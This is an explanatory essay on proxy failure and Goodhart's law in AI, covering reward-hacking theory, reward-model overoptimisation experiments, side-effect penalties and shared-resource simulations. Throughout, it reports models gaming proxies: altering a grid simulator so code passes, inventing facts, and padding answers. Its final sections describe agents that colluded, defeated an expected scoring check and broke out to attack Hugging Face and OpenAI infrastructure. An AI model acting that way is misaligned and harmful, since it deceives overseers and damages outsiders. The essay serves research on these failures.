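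Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for their theory in the fast-food industry. Firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives tied to sales or profit. The theory attributes this difference to who owns the restaurant's long-term value. Franchisees own it, so, like the sole owner of a pasture, they bear the loss if they run the restaurant down to increase this month's sales, whereas an employed manager on commission would not. Other explanations are possible, since franchisees and employees may differ in other ways.

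*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this theory to AI. An AI system is reward hacking when it earns a high score by exploiting gaps in the evaluation, without doing what its designers wanted. In the paper's model, the system divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system's behaviour reflects a mixture of the evaluation and the true objective, and a number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the evaluation dominates.

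Suppose an AI system divides 100 units of effort between the polish and the accuracy of its answers, and the evaluation covers only polish. The principal values both equally, the evaluation gives polish the same weight as the principal does, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 50 each, for a total quality of 14.1. If λ is 0.5, the system gives polish twice the weight of accuracy, so it spends 80 on polish and 20 on accuracy, and the total falls to 13.4. If λ is 0.9, it spends 99 on polish and 1 on accuracy, and the total falls to 10.9.

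Wang and Huang prove that dimensions outside the evaluation never get more effort than they would under the best split, and that the result is worse than it would be under that split. This is a weaker conclusion than net harm, because an AI system can fall short of its best possible performance and still be far more useful than no system at all.

They also argue that reward hacking will get worse without limit as AI systems gain more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, it will cover a shrinking share of what matters. But this does not prove that the harm keeps growing, because many of the unchecked pairs may be unimportant, and the theorem about effort does not establish that the loss rises as coverage falls.

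### Too little information about the goal

In all of these models, the proxy ignores or undervalues something, and the optimiser uses it up. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a bleak conclusion without dividing the true objective into attributes or assuming a limited resource. In its model, the harm occurs because the proxy contains so little information about what the principal wants.

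Marklund and colleagues compare two robots. The first is a humanoid with an untrained neural network, which knows nothing about the world or about anyone's goals. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and pursues a randomly chosen goal. It understands the world very well and may rearrange it into something nobody wants. The researchers call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold that lies somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

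For a highly capable optimiser to stay above the threshold, they prove, the proxy must contain at least

D/p

bits of information about the true objective. Here p is the highest chance that a capable optimiser has, on average across possible environments, of bringing about any one particular outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the results of pursuing a random goal. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The bound grows as p shrinks because it is not enough to identify one good outcome, which may turn out to be unattainable. The proxy has to identify enough alternatives for one of them to be within reach.

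Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the corresponding figure for a random goal is 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which fits in a 300-kilobyte file. The bound is alarming only if good outcomes are vastly rarer than this, which Marklund and colleagues think likely. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that an adequate proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

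The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about another that is almost identical. Human preferences do not fit this assumption. Marklund and colleagues consider a version in which similar outcomes share the same value, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous. They leave other kinds of generalisation to future work, and how much the result matters in practice depends heavily on them.

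One of their examples is an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards fewer outages and code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The system therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

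In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the grid's safety margin is an unmeasured attribute, and the optimiser has used it up. Adding the safety margin to the proxy would fix this case. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually fix a particular failure once they have identified it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Their theorem also avoids Neth's objection to compactness, because they limit the true value of every outcome to between −1 and 1 and don't need any attribute that can fall without end.

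The danger in their model comes from the optimiser's competence, so limiting that competence can help. They prove that weakly optimising even a proxy with very little information about the true objective can beat leaving the robot untrained, provided that some of the equally promising untrained policies would turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The content system's total follows a similar course, rising from 16 to 20 before falling to 14.1.

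## Proxy failures in which no cost is moved

The content system's total fell because the optimiser used up diversity and well-being to raise revenue and engagement. But a proxy can also fail when the optimiser takes nothing from anyone. Some options may score higher on the proxy than they deserve, and an optimiser that searches for the highest score will tend to find them. The comparison with the commons then no longer applies, because the optimiser hasn't shifted a cost onto others as Lloyd's herdsman did to his neighbours.

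### Four types of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant divide proxy failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types, according to why the proxy diverges from the goal. Their classification does not specify whether anyone bears a displaced cost.

A regressional failure comes from random error in the measure. Suppose a school scores every applicant for a tutoring job on one trial lesson and hires the highest scorer. That tutor is probably good but probably also had a good day, so the school should expect the tutor's ordinary lessons to be a little worse. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental type of failure because no inexact measure can avoid it. It moves no cost, because the tutor's good day took nothing from the pupils or the other applicants. The school still did better than it would have by hiring at random.

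An extremal failure happens when a proxy works in ordinary conditions but not at extreme values. This can happen because people fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line through a few points on a curve, or because conditions are different at the extremes. For example, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its readings no longer predict the damage. That error doesn't shift a cost onto anyone. But the nail factory, which kept raising its count by making the nails smaller and weaker, also fits the definition, so an extremal failure can involve a displaced cost or just a bad prediction.

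In a causal failure, people act on a system and change the relationship they were relying on. A planner might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but enough windmills will slow the wind and make the model wrong. A company that owns all the windmills bears the loss from its own forecasting mistake. But if every windmill has a different owner, each new one takes wind from the others, which puts the owners in the same position as Lloyd's herders.

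The simplest causal failure is changing the measure directly, which need not make anything else worse. When a teacher alters pupils' marks, the marks become useless, but the pupils know as much as they did before. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a similar case in AI that Wahi reported. A change to a model's prompt led it to mimic wording, which raised the score for its stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

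In an adversarial failure, someone with different aims responds to the measure. According to a well-known story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A cost does move in this case, because the breeders made money while the officials paid the rewards and local people ended up with more snakes. Campbell's police officers are also an example of adversarial failure.

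### When the best score is partly luck

A regressional failure is simple enough to calculate exactly. Suppose each option's true value, the goal, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is the goal plus an independent error with the same distribution. An option that scores 4 on the proxy then has an expected goal value of 2, because the goal and the error vary equally and so each contributes half of the score on average.

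Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the general rule. When both averages are zero, the goal's expected share of the score is

Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error had three times the variance of the goal, a score of 4 would imply an expected goal of only 1.

Anyone who took the score of 4 at face value would get half of what they expected. Even so, a higher score still means a better option on average. With equal variances, choosing the highest scorer from larger and larger groups gives these results:

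| Options to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average goal of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The gap between the score and the true value of the chosen option keeps growing, but the true value grows too. Searching a list of options changes only which one somebody picks, whereas the tutor's drilling took time from other work. A perfect measure would have found an option worth 3.2 among the 1,000, so the searcher loses 0.9 compared with the best choice, and nobody else is worse off.

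### When errors can be enormous

Normally distributed errors are almost never enormous. Some measures have heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme much more often than under a bell curve. With these measures, a longer search can stop helping or even make results worse.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how the goal changes as the cut-off score for accepting an option rises. In one of their cases, the goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error in the score follows a power law. With the numbers they plotted, doubling the size of an error makes it about 5.7 times rarer, however large it already is. As the cut-off rises, the average goal of the accepted options rises, then falls sharply back to 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

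The best possible option has a goal of 1, and the worst has a goal of 0. To pass a cut-off of 10, the best option needs an error above 9 and the worst needs one above 10. Under the power law, the best option is only 30% more likely to pass. At a cut-off of 100, its advantage shrinks to 2.5%, so nearly everything that passes does so by luck. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution instead, the best option would be about 15,000 times more likely than the worst to pass a cut-off of 10.

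This can happen even when the proxy correlates strongly with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with a correlation of 0.9, being more selective than the top 49% can be counterproductive under such errors. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is the top 14%.

But as long as the error is independent of the goal, the damage is limited. A better option needs less luck to pass any cut-off, so it always has at least as good a chance of passing as a worse one. Selection can lose all the progress it made, but it cannot leave the average below that of a random choice. This limit did not apply to the content system, which finished below its starting point.

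The limit disappears if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected goal can then fall without end, even if the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal. In their example, the worst options have the most extreme errors. Similarly, a patient might choose among unproven remedies by their early results, when the most dangerous remedies have also had the most erratic trials. The remedy with the best result may well be one of the dangerous ones. It would then harm the patient, but it did not get its good result by using up anything the patient valued.

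Their simulation of a recommendation algorithm is similar. The simulated users grow attached to whatever they have already seen, and the designers underestimate how strongly. The designers try 100,000 versions of the algorithm and keep the one with the highest predicted satisfaction. Across all versions, predicted and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. The best version would have given a true satisfaction of 56,539, but the one they keep gives 986. The proxy measures the right thing, user satisfaction, and leaves nothing out, but one number in its formula is wrong.

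Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, looked more closely at errors that depend on the goal. They call the outcome benign if the goal keeps rising towards its maximum even though the proxy becomes a poor guide among the top scorers, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. When goal and error are both normally distributed, the outcome is benign as long as the goal has the larger variance. If the two are independent, with a variance of 2 for the goal and 1 for the error, the goal makes up about two-thirds of a very high score. Dependence alone does not make the goal fall. With the same variances, a covariance of 0.5 lowers the goal's share to five-eighths, and −0.5 raises it to three-quarters.

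The harmful example combines dependence with heavy tails. The goal cannot fall below 0 and averages 1, and large errors tend to occur when the goal is low. With one choice of numbers, options that score above 10 have an average goal value of only about 0.01. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes this worse. If very large errors are rarer, they occur only when the goal is even closer to zero, and the average at the same cut-off drops to about 0.001. So people need to know both how often a proxy has huge errors and which options have them.

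### The measured curves

To find out what happens in real AI systems, researchers need to measure the true objective as well as the proxy. Gao and colleagues did this with reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices and used these as proxies. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The researchers then checked that answer's gold score.

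They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's answers and the selected ones. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α sets how steeply the score rises at first and β how quickly the gains fade. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. These coefficients are gentle ones. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a d of only about 3.2, and reaching 5 would take about 200 billion answers. Some of the measured curves turned down much sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully with up to 60,000, which makes it more than a curve drawn through old data.

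Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, fitted the formula d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the α term to regressional error and most of the β term to extremal failure. Ordinary noise would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, so something else must explain why the gold score falls. They suggest that a proxy might learn from normal answers that longer is better, then give high scores to answers so long that this is no longer true.

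*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. If the peak were exactly proportional to this quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The paper derives the pattern from a simple model of choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, with no trade-offs. The model explains the height of the peak but not any fall after it. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well as the square root (0.990 of the variation, against 0.992), though the square root fits better for the larger ones.

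In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often the true reward falls as a proxy is optimised harder. They simulated small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated networks of states. For each world, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true objective and blended it with the other to make ten proxies of varying accuracy. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This shows that a fall is neither rare nor inevitable, but the figure does not estimate how often real systems fail, because designers do not choose proxies by blending random functions.

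They explain this geometrically, representing each policy (a rule for choosing actions) as a point whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. Inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than a right angle apart. When the point reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

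A displaced cost can make the true reward fall in a way that looks just like the fall Gao and colleagues attribute to prediction errors. Suppose x and y are at least zero, and 2x + y is at most 2. The true reward is x, and the proxy is x + y. Starting with both at zero, the optimiser raises x and y equally until each is 0.67. It can then raise the proxy further only by trading x for y, so it moves along the boundary 2x + y = 2 to x = 0 and y = 2. The proxy rises from 1.33 to 2, while the true reward falls from 0.67 to 0.

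More recent experiments have produced curves of several shapes. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) trained models to satisfy lists of criteria. A weaker AI judge decided whether each answer met the criteria during training, and a stronger judge served as the gold standard. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

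*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions. The model's accuracy was already falling at the earliest checkpoints, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. By the end, the model was 43 percentage points less accurate than before training.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that between 41% and 66% of the final gain in the proxy score in their reinforcement learning runs had no matching gain in the gold score. But the gold score mostly levelled off and never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute this to a penalty that kept the models close to their starting point. Their models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

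Whether training on a flawed score does harm depends on whether its errors favour particular answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, claims that too much training on a flawed score will eventually lower quality, which is too strong as a general rule.

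### Telling a displaced cost from a selected error

Suppose the proxy score equals d and the true score is d(1 − 0.1d), as in the illustration:

| d | Proxy score | True score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The gap could be a displaced cost, meaning that what the proxy measures really has improved by 10 at the end, but the optimiser has used up 10 of something else. It could also be the proxy's own error, meaning that the search has found answers that only look good. The curve is identical in both cases. Gao and colleagues note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the optimiser uses up unmeasured attributes, produces curves very similar to theirs.

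One way to distinguish random error from an omission in the proxy is to measure the winner again with fresh error. In the normal case, an option that scored 4 would score about 2 the second time, because its luck would not repeat. A tutor's drilled pupils would still do well on a second test of the same kind, because they have learned to pass such tests. A repeat measurement therefore does not reveal what the proxy omits, or any error that both measurements share, such as a bias toward long answers.

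A better judge can check whether the proxy is right about what it measures. Yang and colleagues had both judges mark the same criteria. Late in the medical training, the weaker judge wrongly accepted about 40% of the criteria, according to the gold judge, but it never wrongly rejected more than 3.1%. Much of the apparent improvement was therefore not real, even on the criteria that the proxy included.

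The same experiment may still have displaced a cost. Late in the science training, every answer ran to the maximum length and consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which took up space that useful content could have filled. Yang and colleagues also trained a model with a random half of the criteria missing at each step. The ordinary model scored 14 points lower than this one with the gold judge on criteria requiring comparisons, but only 4 points lower on those requiring examples.

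Researchers have to compare each valued attribute separately with its starting level to find out what the optimiser gave up. *Better Call Reward* tracked several features of the legal answers this way. As accuracy fell, the answers gained citations and legal jargon and grew by an average of 86 words. Combining these features into a single score could have hidden the loss of accuracy.

Wang and colleagues found a loss of this kind when they asked their models factual questions before and after training. A model trained on a proxy that favoured displays of diligence learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one, and its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. This drop did not show in the plateaued gold score, which came from a different set of prompts. Models trained on another proxy, which favoured confident detail, invented facts about nonexistent studies, towns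 and companies in 97–100% of tests, compared with 83–95% before training.

They also edited the finished answers, removing one feature at a time and scoring them again. In one set of runs, formatting accounted for 35% of the proxy gain that was not matched by a gain in the gold score. Edits like these can help identify a displaced cost. If removing a feature lowers the proxy score but leaves the true score unchanged, the feature added nothing of value. If the true score rises, the feature was making the answer worse. To show that the feature had displaced something valuable, researchers would also need to put the missing content back and check whether the proxy score falls.

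All of these tests rely on the gold model or judge being right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not capture the difference between the gold model's preferences and what people actually want. If an optimiser used up something that the gold model also ignored, the proxy and gold scores could both keep rising.

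## Who bears the loss, and when cooperation makes it worse

Where an optimiser does displace a cost, somebody has to bear it. Who that is largely decides whether cooperation among the optimisers will help.

Five herders who keep 20 animals each on the model pasture earn 400 apiece, but they could earn 720 apiece with smaller herds. All five miss out on income they want, so they would all benefit from an agreement to keep fewer animals. The tutor who drills pupils for a test has no such reason to change, because the tutor wants the bonus for high scores and gets it, while the school loses the untested work.

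The banana growers of Guadeloupe and Martinique differ from both. They wanted cheap protection from weevils and got it, and they hadn't mismeasured it. Contaminated lobster did not reduce their banana crop, so the growers had no shared interest in using less pesticide. The loss fell on fishing communities who had no part in the decision. This is an ordinary externality, which neither Goodhart's law nor the tragedy of the commons fully describes.

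| Example | Who chooses | Who bears the loss | Would the choosers gain if they all did less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle on a common | Herders | The same herders | Yes |
| Drilling for a test | Tutor | The school, as the tutor's principal | No |
| Pesticide on bananas | Growers | Fishing communities | No |

How we classify a case depends on whose wishes we treat as the true objective. A government that lets growers pursue profit because it wants a prosperous island could regard profit as its proxy and the fisheries as an unmeasured attribute. The pesticide damage would then be a proxy failure, with the government as principal. But the growers' profits would be the same, and they would still have no reason of their own to stop using the pesticide.

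### Side effects

AI researchers have studied this kind of harm mainly as "side effects", which are changes an AI system makes to the world that its objective neither rewards nor penalises. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the objective gives the vase no weight and even a tiny advantage is enough. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they could not list everything else in the room that the robot might damage.

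The vase might belong to the robot's owner, who is the principal, or to an outsider such as a visitor. The objective omits the vase in both cases, but whoever owns the vase bears the loss.

A general penalty for changing the environment would cover both, but it is hard to write. If it measures how much the room has changed from its original state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. They would then have to define "nothing" carefully, because it is dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box to suddenly stop acting.

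Amodei and colleagues also call avoiding side effects "a proxy for the thing we really care about", which is preventing negative externalities. A robot has no reason to avoid a side effect that everybody welcomes, so a penalty on change can fail like any other proxy. If the penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, it penalises the robot for turning off the tap of an overflowing bath but not for walking past.

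A more direct approach is to reward an AI agent for how well others can do afterwards. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen, where one agent prepares a meal and another uses the kitchen after it. An agent loses one point for each step it takes. When the first agent finishes, it also receives a reward based on how well the next agent will be able to do, multiplied by a "caring coefficient".

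They compared this agent with two others, one of which had no additional reward. The other, based on earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues, considered how well it could do the next task itself, so it ignored any differences between the two users. The table gives the first agent's extra steps, followed by the effect on the next agent.

| Task | No concern for the next user | Assumes the next user is like itself | Considers the actual next user |
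|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0; next cannot finish | 1; no effect | 1; no effect |
| Peanut | 0; next cannot finish | 1; next cannot finish | 2; no effect |
| Salt | 0; next cannot finish | 1; next needs 1 more step | 1; no effect |
| Cookies | 0; no effect | 1; next saves 2 steps | 1; next saves 2 steps |

In the salad task, the first agent has to close the fridge or the remaining food spoils. An agent with no concern for the next user leaves it open, which saves one step but makes the next agent's task impossible. In the peanut task, the next agent has an allergy. An agent that imagines itself as the next user just wipes the kitchen down, which is not enough. Only the agent that considers the actual next user spends two steps disinfecting it. In the salt task, a tall agent that plans for itself may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter agent takes longer to reach it.

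In all these cases, the first agent saves far less than the next agent loses, so the next agent would compensate the first for taking the extra step if it could. But it arrives after the first agent has gone, so the two cannot make a deal. The experiments solve this by changing the first agent's objective.

More concern for others can lower the agents' average reward. In another simulated world, the agents need a key to enter a factory, and there is only one. If the first agent is indifferent to the next, it leaves with the key. With a small caring coefficient, it returns the key on its way out, which reduces its own reward slightly and helps the next agent greatly. With a large one, it carries materials to the factory for the next agent, and loses more reward by doing so than the next agent gains.

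Outsiders may also disagree with one another. In a third experiment, six agents enter a room from different points to play with a doll, and the first decides where to leave it. If it maximises the average result, it leaves the doll close to the majority. If it protects the worst-off, it leaves the doll where the longest walk is as short as possible. If it is penalised only for harm, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one of the six. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave their agents good information about what the others wanted, and did not address the harder problem of how an agent would get it.

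### What merging changes

Suppose that one owner buys out several optimisers and maximises their combined result. If optimiser i wants as much as possible of uᵢ, the new owner maximises

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

Any harm one of them does to another lowers this sum, so the owner takes it into account. The sum still omits harm to anyone else, because each uᵢ omitted it.

On the model pasture, the herders harm only one another, so merging all five into one owner cuts the herd from 100 to 60 and raises the total yield from 2,000 to 3,600.

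Suppose five tutors at five schools each drill pupils for six hours a week, and each leaves their school 12 worse off, for a total loss of 60. If an agency takes over all five tutors and collects the same bonuses, it will also have each of them drill for six hours, and the total loss will still be 60. Merging these optimisers doesn't reduce the loss, because they share a bad proxy and none of them was lowering another's bonuses.

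When outsiders bear part of the cost, merging can help them by accident. Suppose each animal on the pasture also fouls a stream and costs a village 10. Five separate herders keep 100 animals, so the village loses 1,000. A single owner keeps 60, so the village loses only 600, although the owner cares no more about it than the herders did. The loss falls because competition had led the herders to keep too many animals. The best herd for everyone together, including the village, would be 55.

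Merging or cooperating has the opposite effect if the optimisers' harmful activities help one another. Suppose ten thieves could all use a new tool for opening locks. The tool costs its maker 5 and is worth 1 to each thief. A thief who considers only personal gain will not make it, because he would spend 5 to gain 1. If the ten act as a group, they will make it, because the group spends 5 and gains 10. If using the tool costs the householders 20, total value falls by 15.

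The villagers Ostrom studied had to overcome the same temptation to leave the work to others before they could protect their pastures, but the householders are safer when the thieves give in to it.

Cooperation can also repair a proxy failure if the bargainers together want everything of value. In the earlier example of a content recommendation system, the squares of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being can sum to at most 100. A single optimiser that counts only revenue and engagement ends with a true total of 14.1. In the bargaining version, each of the four attributes has its own optimiser, and each optimiser gets zero if the four fail to agree.

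The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard solution, which is to choose the outcome with the largest product of the four gains. That outcome is 5 for each attribute, for a true total of 20, the highest possible. Each optimiser has only one part of the true objective as its goal, and the bargain combines the parts.

The illustration depends on several conditions:

- If only the revenue and engagement optimisers bargain, they agree on 7.07 each and leave nothing for the other attributes. The total is 14.1, as it was with one optimiser.
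- If a failed negotiation leaves the system at its starting point, with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for the others, there is no deal that all four would accept. The system is already on its trade-off frontier, so it stays at 16.
- If well-being really matters twice as much as each of the others, equal bargaining power gives a total of 25, when the best state would give 26.5.

This makes Neth's bargaining analogy more concrete. Adding more negotiators for the attributes already present does nothing for the absent ones.

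### Talking at a commons

Even when everyone would gain from an agreement, each person has reason to doubt that the others will keep it, since each could gain more by breaking it. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", meaning that promises do not bind people unless someone can punish those who break them.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), a laboratory study of volunteers drawing on a shared resource. The working-paper version describes groups that could talk, either once or repeatedly, groups that could punish one another but not talk, and groups that could do both. Groups that could talk repeatedly earned much more of the possible return than groups that could not talk, even though nobody enforced their promises. Punishment alone did much less good, because the fines and the cost of imposing them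 used up most of what the group gained. The groups that did best talked first and then chose their own system of fines.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put AI systems in a similar position. In their simulation, GovSim, five AI agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and can discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good. A run lasts at most twelve months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a shared pasture and to a river that several factories pollute.

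The five can catch a total of 50 tons a month from a full lake without shrinking the stock. That is 10 tons each, or 120 tons each over the year. If they empty the lake in the first month, they each get about 20 tons, so ruining it makes all of them worse off by their own standard.

Still, an agent can gain by taking more than its share. Suppose it takes 20 tons while the other four take 10 each. The lake starts the next month with 80 tons, and the group must cut its catch from 50 tons to 30 for the lake to refill. If they divide the cut equally, the greedy agent has gained 10 tons and lost 4, while each of the others has lost 4. The group loses 10 tons overall.

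Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each setting, and counted the runs in which the resource lasted all twelve months. It did so in 53.3% of runs with GPT-4o, 46.7% with Claude 3 Opus, 40% with GPT-4-turbo, 20% with Qwen-110B and 6.7% with GPT-4. It never lasted that long with the other eight models in the main results, most of which usually exhausted it in the first month.

Discussion reduced overuse here too. Among the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, overuse rose by 22% when the discussions were removed. In most of the conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below what the resource could sustain. In a separate test, models chose a catch without discussion, and none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time.

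The failures may not have been tragedies of the commons in Hardin's sense. In the standard model, herders would make the same choices even with a better forecast, whereas Piatti and colleagues attribute many of GovSim's collapses to the agents' failure to work out the long-term effects of their actions. The resource lasted four months longer on average when they added a sentence that told each agent how much everyone could take before the stock shrank and asked it to consider what would happen if everyone took more. The improvement could come from better arithmetic, more restraint, or having an obvious number to agree on.

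The agreements were also fragile. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% (eight of 15 runs) to 33.3% (five of 15). In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a great deal at first, then cut back after the others argued with it.

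The GovSim survival rates describe models from 2024, and AI agents have since become far more capable. Later studies kept the shared lake but changed other conditions. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) again used five copies of one model in each simulation. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used newer models, including GPT-4.1, in groups of three and five. Each group also used a single model, so that differences in ability would not make some agents leaders and others followers. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removed both the discussions and the hint about what happens if everyone takes too much. Its agents can see what the others caught in earlier rounds but cannot communicate, much like the volunteers in the laboratory groups that could not talk.

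In all of these experiments, only the agents themselves can be harmed, because nobody else lives by the lake. Success means that the agents cooperate, and a group that cooperates perfectly harms no one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a much larger scale, and outsiders bore much of the loss. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. It had to break into a piece of test software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code, the "flag", as proof.

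METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

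According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes teams responding around the clock and analysing a log of more than 17,000 events. The company also had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials, as SecurityBrief UK reported, but the agents' scores did not include any of this work.

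OpenAI, the agents' principal, also lost. The agents broke into part of its research infrastructure, and it delayed training runs while it investigated. The agents gained nothing either. They already had a way to work out the correct flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, and they put much of their effort into defeating that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

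As with the ruined lake, the optimisers failed by their own standard. But they failed because they were wrong about the scorer, not because they had used up something they all needed, and an agreement to do less would not have changed their scores.

The agents did have some real commons to manage. In early July, before the attack, heavy use by agents caused an outage of the service they were using to communicate. Later the message board became so crowded that some agents set up separate mailboxes. The agents also developed rules for shared equipment that let an agent place a hold on something or veto another's plan. Some agents ignored the holds and blocked others' work, but in many cases the rules worked. Like the villagers of Törbel, the agents could make rules for what they shared, but these rules made them more effective at a project that harmed other people.

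### What cooperation added

METR judged that the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them. It later found a way to read files on the company's servers, and after another agent published a working version, hundreds abandoned other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at this stage took part.

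Some of the research required experiments that could ruin an agent's chance of passing. For example, an agent might have to permanently disable the software it was meant to break into so that the others could learn what happened. Coordinators looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. An agent that cared only about its own result would normally leave such an experiment to somebody else, as each of the thieves left the tool to the others. METR looked for free-riding and did not notice any.

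This makes the incident a good example of cooperation increasing harm to outsiders. More selfish agents might still have tried to cheat, but they would have had less reason to share what they found or to sacrifice themselves for information. The comparison is hypothetical, since nobody has rerun the test with agents that refuse to help one another.

### How far score-seeking explains it

The simplest explanation is that the agents were optimising a proxy. OpenAI used the score to measure how well its models could exploit software, and the agents looked for other ways to get it.

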